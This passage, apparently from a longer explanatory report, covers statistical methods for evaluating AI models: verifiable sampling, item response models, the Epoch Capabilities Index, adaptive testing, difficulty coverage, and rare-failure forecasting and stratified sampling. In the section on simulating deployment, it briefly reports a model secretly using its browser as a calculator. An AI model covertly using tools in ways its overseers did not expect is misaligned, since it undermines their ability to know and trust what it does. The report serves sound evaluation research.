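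A test owner who wants to keep most tasks private for longer could reveal a random sample for inspection, but outsiders would have to trust that the sample was random. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to prove that it was. The owner registers a hash of every task with several independent servers. A public network that issues a new random number every three seconds then determines which tasks the owner must reveal. If the owner must reveal 100 of 1,000 tasks and 50 of the 1,000 are bad, the sample will include at least one bad task more than 99% of the time, but if only one task is bad, the chance of revealing it is 10%.

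An owner could cheat by registering the same tasks several times and showing only the most flattering draw. With ten bad tasks in 1,000, the chance of getting a draw that contains none of them rises from 35% with one draw to 88% with five. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the owner and the auditors agree on a name for the audit beforehand. Each server accepts only one registration under that name.

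The bank could use the same method to choose its 300 test chats by registering hashes of all 30,000 before the draw. Anyone could then confirm that the bank had not picked the easy ones. But the proof covers only the registered chats, so it would not reveal whether the bank had deleted its assistant's worst failures from the log before registering the rest.

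## Item response models: separating task difficulty from model ability

Preregistration makes a single score more trustworthy, but readers also compare scores across tests, and tests differ in difficulty. A model that scores 12% on GDPx may well be better than one that scores 40% on Agents' Last Exam. School examiners have the same problem when two groups of students take different exams. They solve it with an *item response model*, which jointly estimates the difficulty of each task (or item) and the ability of each test taker.

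### From odds to ability and difficulty

Suppose every model has a strength, every task has a resistance, and the odds of success are the strength divided by the resistance. A model of strength 6 then has odds of 3 on a task of resistance 2, or a 75% chance. If the resistance doubles, the odds halve. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. With ability *θ* as the natural logarithm of strength and difficulty *b* as that of resistance, the logarithm of the odds is *θ* − *b*, and the chance of success is

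*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))).

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Statisticians call the resulting model the one-parameter model, because difficulty is the only parameter for each task, or the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch.

| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

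If model A scores 73% on tasks of difficulty 0 and model B scores 50% on tasks of difficulty 1, both have an estimated ability of 1. The 23-point gap between their scores comes entirely from the difference in task difficulty, and both should score about 12% on tasks of difficulty 3.

The analyst estimates difficulties from the same results as abilities. Suppose model C takes both sets of tasks and scores 60% on A's and 35% on B's. Its log odds are 0.4 on A's set and −0.6 on B's, so B's set is one unit harder, whatever C's ability is. With many models and tasks, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models solved which tasks. The predictions depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. The analyst therefore has to fix the zero point by convention.

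Item response models deal well with selection by overall difficulty. If a tester keeps only tasks that are hard for models in general, every score falls, but the estimated abilities stay about the same because the estimated task difficulties account for the drop.

### Discrimination and guessing

In the one-parameter model, the gap in difficulty between two tests should be the same for every model that takes both. But GDPx is 1.7 units harder than Agents' Last Exam when the gap is estimated from Opus 5.5's scores, and 2.3 units harder when it is estimated from DeepSeek 4.1 Flash's. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance, or GDPx may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

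The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each task a *discrimination*, *a*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

A model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty has an 88% chance of solving the task if its discrimination, *a*, is 2, and a 62% chance if *a* is 0.5. When discrimination is close to zero, weak models do almost as well as strong ones, which can be a sign that the answer key is wrong.

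The three-parameter model adds a guessing rate, *c*, and the chance of success becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*P*. On a question with four options, *c* might be 0.25. A model that answers at random then scores 25%, and one whose ability equals the question's difficulty scores 62.5%. Without the guessing rate, the analyst would place the first model's ability only 1.1 units below the question's difficulty, when it could be any distance below.

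### One scale for 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the two-parameter equation, but its items are whole benchmarks instead of single questions. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Models don't all have to take the same ones, because models that took several benchmarks link them together, as model C linked the two sets of tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach. In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score is

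1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope, which plays the role of discrimination. Epoch stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

The ARC-AGI and WeirdML benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of nearly equal capability better, but only over a narrow range.

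These recent values come from Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the October values, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the November ones.

| Model | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not yet released | 174 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | |

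The score gap implied by Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra depends on the benchmark's slope. Where Astra would score 50%, Fable 5.2 should score about 74% if the slope is 0.21 and 60% if it is 0.08. The formula predicts much smaller gaps on ARC-AGI and WeirdML, where Fable 5.2 should score over 99% and 91%, against 99% and 87% for Astra. The index can only separate the leading models if it keeps adding harder benchmarks.

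In November, Epoch changed how it estimates the values, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The new method produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model, from which Epoch can calculate the chance that one model is better than another. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1. The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

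Perfect scores are a problem for any such model because 100% corresponds to infinite log odds, so Epoch counts them as 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects that the choice of cut-off affects the results. For example, at ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% puts it only 22 points above. A model's other results make its estimate less extreme, and Epoch only includes models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

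The scale also depends on the equation. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index with IQ and points out that modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. A rise from 130 to 140 equals a rise from 160 to 170 on the scale, but the two need not represent equal progress.

### Choosing the next question

A fixed test involves a trade-off between precision and the range of ability it covers. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains that questions of equal difficulty measure ability precisely but only within a narrow range, while questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range but leave few questions at any one level. An adaptive test avoids this trade-off by giving stronger test takers harder questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models.

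Their method first fits a two-parameter model to other models' results on each question. The test itself starts with a fixed question, estimates the new model's ability from its answer, and then picks the unused question with the most *Fisher information*. For a question with discrimination *a* and chance of success *P*, this is

*a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

An adaptive test updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer and continues until it reaches a set number of questions. If every question has a discrimination of 1, a question the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units of information, compared with 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so 100 questions at 50% give the same precision as about 278 at 90%. Doubling a question's discrimination quadruples its information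 at the same chance of a correct answer.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six models with between 2.8 and 65 billion parameters, using 61 to 94 saved copies of each from different points in its training. The questions came from six benchmarks, and the researchers estimated the question parameters from the results of 102 other models. To measure validity, they used each copy's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. To measure noise, they added up how much the score changed between successive copies. Lower is better in both halves of the table.

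| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Noise, 10 questions | Noise, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, share correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, nearly all of the small gain in validity came from estimating ability instead of counting correct answers, and all of the reduction in noise came from choosing questions adaptively. Adaptive testing matters most when each question is expensive. Ten adaptive questions predicted ranks almost as well as 500 random ones scored in the usual way.

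An adaptive test can also stop once its estimate is precise enough. For one of the six models, this took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

The adaptive tests also avoided mislabelled questions. A test of 100 random questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive version. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, so the *a*² in the formula makes an adaptive test unlikely to select them. But a sound question can also have low discrimination, if it tests a skill at which strong models are no better than weak ones. An adaptive test will tend to skip those questions too, although they are some of the best evidence of jaggedness.

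An adaptive test adjusts its questions until each model gets about half of them right, so the share of correct answers is a poor measure of performance on real work. To estimate a success rate, the tester has to combine the model's ability, estimated from the adaptive test, with the difficulties of a representative sample of tasks. Suppose 70% of the questions to a help desk have difficulty −1, 25% have difficulty 1 and 5% have difficulty 3. A model of ability 1 should solve about 75% of them. If the shares were 40%, 40% and 20%, the same model should solve only 58%.

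### Selection that the model cannot undo

An adaptive test uses a model's earlier answers to choose the next question, so each question is included before its answer is known. In failure hunting, the tester sees the answer before deciding whether to include the question, which biases the item response model's estimate of ability. If the tester keeps every failure and one success in ten, the model's odds of success in the recorded results are a tenth of its true odds. Its estimated ability then falls by the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3 units, even if the difficulty of every task is correct.

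Models closely related to that one probably share some of its failures, so their ability estimates will also be too low. If the tester recorded how many successes she dropped, she can add the 2.3 units back, which is the same correction as weighting by the chance of inclusion.

The same problem can affect an index of benchmarks. *General capability* notes that the benchmarks partly depend on the models. If researchers designed many recent benchmarks around the failures of one company's models, the index could underestimate those models' capabilities.

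The equation can predict results on harder tasks of the same kind, with growing uncertainty, but it cannot supply evidence about kinds of task that nobody sampled. The Remote Labor Index, for example, has no bookkeeping projects, and difficulty estimates for its animation projects would not show how well a model keeps accounts. The capability index has the same limit. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index fell short of Epoch's employee standard on Epoch's own work tasks.

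### One ability or several

The equations so far give each model one ability. Suppose a test has 50 mathematics tasks and 50 picture tasks, all of difficulty 1. One model solves 44 of the mathematics tasks and 6 of the picture tasks, and another solves 25 of each. Both solve half the tasks, so both get an ability of 1, although the first is extremely jagged.

The unevenness still shows in the *misfit*, the difference between predicted and observed results. The equation predicts that the jagged model will solve 25 mathematics tasks, give or take about 3.5, but it solved 44. Checking the predictions by kind of task reveals this, but a leaderboard that shows only the ability hides it.

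Epoch AI publishes separate capability values for some fields. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate capability using only the benchmarks in one field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra then had an overall value of 166, compared with 164 for Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A programmer choosing by overall value would therefore have picked the model that scored lower in software engineering. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also warns that highly specialised models may get a low overall value despite being very capable in their own field.

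A single number works well if a *general factor*, one underlying ability, explains most of the differences between models' scores. How much it explains depends heavily on which models are compared. Suppose general capability has a standard deviation of 12 points across all models since 2023, and a model's strength in a given field departs from its general capability with a standard deviation of 3. The general factor then explains 144/(144 + 9), or 94%, of the variation. Among this year's leading models, general capability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, and the general factor would then explain 50% if the field-level deviation stayed at 3. A high percentage from a wide range of models is therefore weak support for using one number to choose between the leaders. Lee's figures fit this pattern. Astra's strength differs by 6 points between fields, which is much less than the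 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2 but more than the gaps between most of the current leaders.

Hofmann and colleagues found signs of more than one ability even on older multiple-choice tests. Estimating a single ability across all six benchmarks gave worse results than estimating a separate one for each. An item response model with several abilities at once also did worse, perhaps because 102 AI models are too few to estimate so many parameters.

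A single ability score fails most clearly when the comparison includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, observes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single scale cannot place people above these models on one test and below them on the other. The post therefore gives each model and each group of people four abilities. This restores a capability profile, but it requires enough results on every axis.

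### Tasks that are hard only for AI

A model can also be jagged, relative to what people expect, without causing any misfit. If every AI model miscounts the chairs in a photograph, an analysis of AI results alone assigns the task a high difficulty, so the failures look normal even though a child could count them.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how far difficulty for models differs from difficulty for people. The researchers fitted the one-parameter model to six benchmarks, using results from 4,354 to 5,870 models on each, then compared the resulting difficulty estimates with indicators of difficulty for people, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. The strongest was 0.56, between difficulty and answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems.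 On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlation with answer length was −0.28. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another.

Length is a crude measure of how hard a task is for people, so some of these weak correlations may reflect poor measures. The newer Qwen3 models, which weren't used to estimate the model-based difficulties, did steadily worse as estimated difficulty rose. Test builders therefore can't ensure an even spread of difficulty for AI by spreading tasks evenly over human grade levels or completion times.

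Kordi and colleagues then sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the gap grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than before. If performance on all the questions depended on one ability, training that raised it should have helped at every level. The result is only indirect evidence against a single ability, because training on a small set of questions can also teach a model habits that help only on those questions.

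### Few models and many relatives

A large school exam has many thousands of test takers, while an AI benchmark often has more questions than models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that the precision of a question's estimated difficulty depends mainly on how many different models have answered it. Suppose 25 models all have an ability equal to a question's difficulty. Even if we knew their abilities exactly, the estimated difficulty would have a standard error of 0.4 units, and the 95% interval would allow a success rate from about 31% to 69%. A hundred models would halve the standard error. Asking the same 25 models again would make each model's result more certain but would not add test takers.

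Many models are also closely related, such as different sizes of one model or versions with extra training. The usual standard error calculation treats them as independent, and Takayama and Shimizu warn that theirs does too. Suppose 100 models come from 20 families of five, and results within a family correlate at 0.5 on a given question after accounting for ability. A standard formula from survey sampling divides the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, which is 3. The 100 models then provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the true standard error is 1.7 times the reported one. The thousands of models in Kordi and colleagues' data include many related ones, so their effective number is also much smaller than the raw count.

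Takayama and Shimizu try to get more information from each model by using the probabilities it assigns to the options in a multiple-choice question, which are available for some models. One model might give the right option 90% and another 40%, with 20% for each of the other three. Ordinary marking counts both as correct, but their *fractional responses* are 0.9 and 0.4. The method fits these fractions and right-or-wrong results in one two-parameter model. In simulations, adding models with fractional responses improved the estimates of difficulty more than adding the same number with right-or-wrong results. Adding noisy right-or-wrong results to precise fractional ones sometimes made the estimates worse, because the method gave both the same weight.

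The method is less useful for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the next word no longer shows how likely they are to reach the right option. Ability estimates can also depend on the testing procedure. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards, estimated ability shifted systematically between the two procedures. On a common scale, a difference in how two models were tested can therefore look like a difference in ability.

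A shortage of strong models is a particular problem for adaptive tests. Questions that none of the earlier models solved all get the same maximum difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a better new model will quickly reach these questions, which the test has no way to rank by difficulty. They recommend refitting the difficulties regularly with results from new models. GDPx's finance and law tasks, on which nearly every model scored zero, would have this problem.

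### Releasing results item by item

Epoch can build its index from published averages because it treats each benchmark as one item. Estimating the difficulty of individual tasks requires a record of which model solved which task, and most test builders publish only averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for requiring the release of these records in a standard format. Every test run already produces the records, but testers usually discard them or keep them private.

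The paper compares two groups of models to show what average scores leave out. Newer models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than older ones had on the easier MMLU, but the averages can't show whether the newer models are more capable or had seen the questions in training. With results for each question, an analyst could check whether the gains are concentrated on questions that have appeared online, look for questions that strong models fail more often than weak ones, and test whether a single ability can account for the results. The paper notes that professional standards for educational tests call for this kind of evidence before anyone reports a single score as a summary of ability.

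To show that such releases are practical, the project behind the paper built OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry stores the original task, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score. An analyst could therefore check whether two models had the same instructions, which would help explain shifts between leaderboards. But the collection averages only about 67 responses per item, and some datasets have results from as few as 11 models, so many of the difficulty estimates will still be imprecise.

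The paper also answers the objections that publishing tasks lets developers train on them and that a common format burdens researchers. It treats both problems as manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on poorly checked scores. For private tests, one compromise is to publish an ID for each task, the model version and the score, but not the task's text. Outsiders could then fit an item response model and reweight the results, but they could not read a task to find out why strong models keep failing it.

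## What representative samples cost: few hard tasks and imprecise profiles

Testers can also use difficulty estimates to examine the benchmark itself, by ordering its tasks from easiest to hardest and seeing where they cluster and where there are gaps. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and other fields. The paper judges a benchmark by how evenly its tasks cover the range of difficulty, and a sample that mirrors real work will often do badly by that standard.

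### A test score as an average over difficulty

Sun and colleagues put difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model's success rate on tasks of difficulty *z* is *s*(*z*), its expected score on a test of *n* tasks is

(1/*n*) Σ*s*(*z*ᵢ).

The score therefore depends on how well the model does at each difficulty and how many tasks the test has at that difficulty. Suppose model A solves 95% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, while model B solves 90% and 60%. On a test with nine easy tasks for every hard one, A scores higher, with 88.5% to B's 87%. With equal numbers of each, B scores higher, with 75% to A's 62.5%.

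The paper uses two measures. The first is the Wasserstein distance between the test's mix of difficulties and a target mix, which is the average distance the tasks would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other. The second is the largest gap, which is the longest stretch of the scale that contains no task.

If five tasks have difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, those difficulties would have to change to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to be evenly spread. The average change is 0.22, which is the set's distance from an even spread. The largest gap, between 0.3 and 1, is 0.7.

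### Ranking errors and invisible improvements

The paper's first theorem limits how far the wrong mix of difficulties can distort a comparison. Let *D* be one model's lead over another on the benchmark, *T* its lead under the target mix, and *W* the distance between the two mixes. *L* is the fastest rate at which the lead changes along the difficulty scale. Then

|*D* − *T*| ≤ *LW*.

If the size of the lead under the target mix is greater than *LW*, the benchmark ranks the two models correctly. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has a distance *W* of 0.164 from an even spread of difficulty. If one model's lead grows steadily from zero on the easiest problems to 20 points on the hardest, *L* is 0.2, and the benchmark misstates the lead by at most 3.3 points. If the lead jumps by 60 points within a tenth of the difficulty scale, *L* is 6 and the limit is 98 points, which is too loose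 to guarantee much.

These limits apply to expected scores. A second version of the theorem allows for luck in the models' answers, which adds 12 points to the limits at 95% confidence for 500 tasks with one attempt each.

Another theorem is about a developer who wants to know whether training has helped. Suppose the model improves by some fixed amount across a stretch of the difficulty scale of width *w*, the benchmark's largest gap is *G*, and the developer uses a statistical test with false-alarm probability *α*. If *w* ≤ *G*, the improvement can fit entirely inside the gap, where it changes no result, so no such test can guarantee a better chance than *α* of detecting it, however often the model repeats the tasks. If *w* > *G*, the stretch must include at least one task, so the guaranteed chance of detection approaches 100% as the number of repeats grows.

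This is a worst case, and the gains from real training rarely stop at such a sharp boundary. In Kordi and colleagues' training experiment, gains spread to tasks of similar difficulty, so some of the improvement would probably show up on tasks next to the gap.

The theory also fits poorly with the way Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty. They use the one-parameter model, in which the more able of two AI models has a better chance on every task. If that equation held exactly, changing the mix of difficulties could never reverse the expected ranking, and any improvement would help at least slightly on every task. Rankings can reverse, and improvements can be limited to certain tasks, only to the extent that real AI models depart from the equation.

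### Uneven mixes and large gaps in 25 benchmarks

For most of the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues ran 12 models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, between 4 and 32 times on each task. For four tests of AI agents they used published results. They found a distance of at least 0.10 from an even spread in 10 of the 25 benchmarks, and a largest gap of at least 0.10 in 8. These are some of the results:

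| Benchmark | Tasks | Distance from even spread | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Mini) | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 |

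The 0.10 cutoff is arbitrary, and one logic test missed the first list with a distance of 0.099. The gap estimates are also rough, with standard deviations of 0.017 to 0.041.

Short tests have large gaps partly by chance. If someone drew 30 tasks at random from an even spread, the largest gap would average about 0.14, so the AIME's gap of 0.158 mostly reflects how short the exam is. The same calculation for HumanEval's 164 tasks gives about 0.035, a fifth of its actual largest gap. As Sun and colleagues point out, a gap can hide progress whatever caused it.

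A more serious limitation is that the two measures scale each benchmark separately, setting its easiest task to difficulty 0 and its hardest to 1. A test made entirely of easy tasks can therefore look evenly spread. The measures describe how well a test covers its own range of difficulty, but not whether that range includes very hard tasks, which difficulty coverage also requires.

### Writing tasks to fill the gaps

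Sun and colleagues also offer BenchFill, a method for filling gaps. It aims for the middle of a gap and picks the four existing tasks closest to that difficulty. A language model rewrites each task in four ways, using nearby tasks and their difficulties as a guide. A second model checks the answers. Then the 12 original models attempt the new tasks so that the researchers can estimate how hard the tasks are. The best new tasks become the starting point for the next round. After at most eight rounds, the method keeps the task closest to the middle of the gap, and at least three human experts review it.

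Adding three tasks to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed tasks would have reduced it by 35%, and the same number of rewrites without the guidance reduced it by 18%.

The researchers then tested whether filling a gap helps an exam detect progress. For each of three 30-question AIME exams, they gave one model light training meant to improve it near a gap, and tested it before and after with 32 attempts per question. The gain was not significant on any of the original exams, but it was significant on all three when one BenchFill question was added to each.

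But the published averages imply that the model's success rate on the added question rose by 72, 84 and 100 percentage points in the three cases, while its average on the other 30 questions rose by about one point or less. The experiment confirms that a well-chosen question can detect a very narrow improvement, but it is only weak evidence that ordinary training produces such improvements, because the researchers set out to create them.

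### Even coverage or the mix of real work

Sun and colleagues justify the even spread by proving that it is the only mix of tasks that always shows one model's full average lead over another, wherever on the difficulty scale that lead occurs. When nobody knows where the lead occurs, an even spread therefore has a better worst case than any other mix. Suppose one model leads by 10 points on average. The whole lead might come from a 20-point advantage on the easier half of the scale, or on the harder half. A test with 80% of its weight on the easier half would show a lead of 16 points in the first case and 4 in the second, while an evenly weighted test would show 10 in both.

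They offer an even mix as a default for testers who have stated no purpose, and say an uneven mix is fine if it matches what the tester wants to know. Whether a mix is even depends on the scale, because tasks spread evenly over log odds of success will not be spread evenly over, say, the hours a person needs to complete them.

Anyone sampling real work has a purpose, and the default of an even spread then gives the wrong answer. Suppose 90% of a firm's tasks fall in the easiest third of the scale, 8% in the middle third and 2% in the hardest, and a model solves 90%, 50% and 10% of them respectively. The model would succeed on 85.2% of the firm's work but score only 50% on a test spread evenly across the scale. If the tasks are spread evenly within each third, a perfectly representative sample of the firm's work has a distance of 0.29 from an even spread, farther than any of the 25 benchmarks,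 even though its distance from the firm's own target is zero.

The even test is more useful for tracking progress. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that benchmarks separate AI systems mostly through tasks close to the frontier of what the systems can do, and that this frontier moves. The firm's model already solves 90% of the easiest tasks, so its success rate on them can rise by at most 10 points. The rate could rise by 50 points on the middle group and 90 on the hardest, but a representative sample has few tasks from either. GDPx, at the other extreme, consists almost entirely of hard tasks.

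A tester who starts with a large collection can choose subsets for different purposes. Sun and colleagues describe a simple way to prune a benchmark until it matches any target mix of difficulty. They pruned eight mathematics benchmarks to an even spread of difficulty and compared each one's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. Pruning raised the average rank correlation from 0.89 to 0.93. Most of the gain came from Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.79, while three other benchmarks did not change. A firm that knew how hard its real work was could use the same procedure to select tasks that match it, or could weight the tasks instead and keep them all.

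### Four very hard tasks in 220

If 2% of real tasks are very hard, a random sample of 220, the size of GDPval's public set, will contain about four of them. A random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none.

Four tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that solves 10% of such tasks will fail all four about two times in three, and a model that fails all four could still have a true success rate as high as 53%.

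The overall score wouldn't reliably show an improvement on very hard tasks either. If a new model solved 40% of them instead of 10%, and was otherwise the same, its success rate on the firm's work would rise by 0.6 points. The standard error of a score on 220 random tasks is about 2.4 points, so the tester couldn't distinguish that rise from sampling error. To get 100 very hard tasks by simple random sampling, the tester would need 5,000 tasks.

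METR ran short of hard tasks when measuring time horizons. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval was wide largely because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. In late January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the best models (METR, 2026).

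That relief was short-lived. As of March, METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. In May it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR also acknowledges that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. This keeps the test useful for longer, but it risks the selection bias that comes with failure hunting.

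Measuring high reliability also takes many tasks. METR estimates that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths. This fits a simple calculation, in which a model that passes 300 random tasks in a row could still have a failure rate of up to 1%. The measurement also requires that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to fall short of 99% reliability at every length.

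### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

For safety, the rarest cases can matter most. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that test sets usually have hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a type of case makes up a share *ε* of the population, the chance that a test of *m* cases misses it and a deployment of *N* cases meets it is

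(1 − *ε*)^*m* × [1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*],

as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) sets out. For a type that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, with a test of 1,000 conversations and a deployment of a million, that chance is 90%. The deployment would meet about 100 such cases.

OpenAI has instead tried using a very large representative sample of about 1.3 million recent ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replacing the old model's last reply in each conversation with one written by the new model. Graders then count how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour.

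Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared simulated deployment with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused bad behaviour in the past. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the usual test in 7 of 13. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's predicted rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for the model secretly using its browser as a calculator, which was 21 times as common as predicted, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment closely enough.

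Even this method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial tests for rare dangers. These tests can find such a failure but can't measure how often it happens.

Extrapolation is another option. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* measures how likely each test query is to produce a harmful reply, and tracks how the highest of these probabilities grow with sample size. The method can use 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 100,000. It assumes that the worst cases in deployment continue the pattern seen in the test, so the forecast doesn't account for a separate type of danger that is missing from the test.

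### Sampling hard tasks more heavily

Stratified sampling falls between a plain random sample and a search for failures. The tester divides the work into groups, takes extra tasks from the rare ones, and weights each group's results by its real share of the work. The table compares three ways of allocating 300 tasks across the firm's work. The errors are standard errors in percentage points, and the first design assumes that the random sample contains the expected 270, 24 and 6 tasks.

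| Group | Share of work | Success rate | Error, 300 random tasks | Error, 100 per group | Error, 200, 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Hard | 8% | 50% | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Very hard | 2% | 10% | 12.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| All work | 100% | 85.2% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

With 100 tasks per group, the weighted estimate is still 0.9 × 90% + 0.08 × 50% + 0.02 × 10% = 85.2%. The error for the very hard group falls from about 12 points to 3, while the error for the overall score rises from 2.1 to 2.7, which is worthwhile for anyone who cares about the hardest work. The split of 200, 50 and 50 is even better for most purposes, because it gives a slightly more precise overall estimate than the random sample and cuts the error for the very hard group by about two thirds.

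A tester who cares only about the overall score would do something quite different. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models cheaply, uses a formula that goes back to Neyman. The best number of tasks from a group is proportional to

*WS*/√*c*,

where *W* is the group's share of the work, *S* the standard deviation of its results, and *c* the cost of running one task. With equal costs, the formula splits the 300 tasks into about 256, 38 and 6. This lowers the overall error to 1.8 points but leaves the very hard group as badly measured as before. If very hard tasks cost more to run, as they usually do, the formula assigns even fewer.

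The gain over simpler designs is often small. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) estimated the average score in a collection of student essays and found that giving each group its optimal share of the sample did little better than sampling in proportion to group size. This is probably because the groups with the most variable results were small, so extra essays from them barely affected the average. Oversampling hard tasks is worthwhile only when the tester wants to know about the hard tasks themselves.

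Oversampling hard tasks also requires knowing which tasks are hard before drawing the sample. How long a task takes people is often a poor predictor of how hard it is for AI. A tester could instead run a cheap model on thousands of tasks, then sample its failures at a high rate and its successes at a low one. Because she knows both rates, she can weight the results to remove the bias that ordinary failure hunting would cause. A few mislabelled tasks can still make the overall estimate unstable, because with 100 tasks per group, each ordinary task has 45 times the weight of a very hard one.

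### False jaggedness from small groups

A test can be divided by kind of task as well as by difficulty. A capability profile needs enough tasks of each kind, but representative tests often have too few because real work comes in so many kinds.

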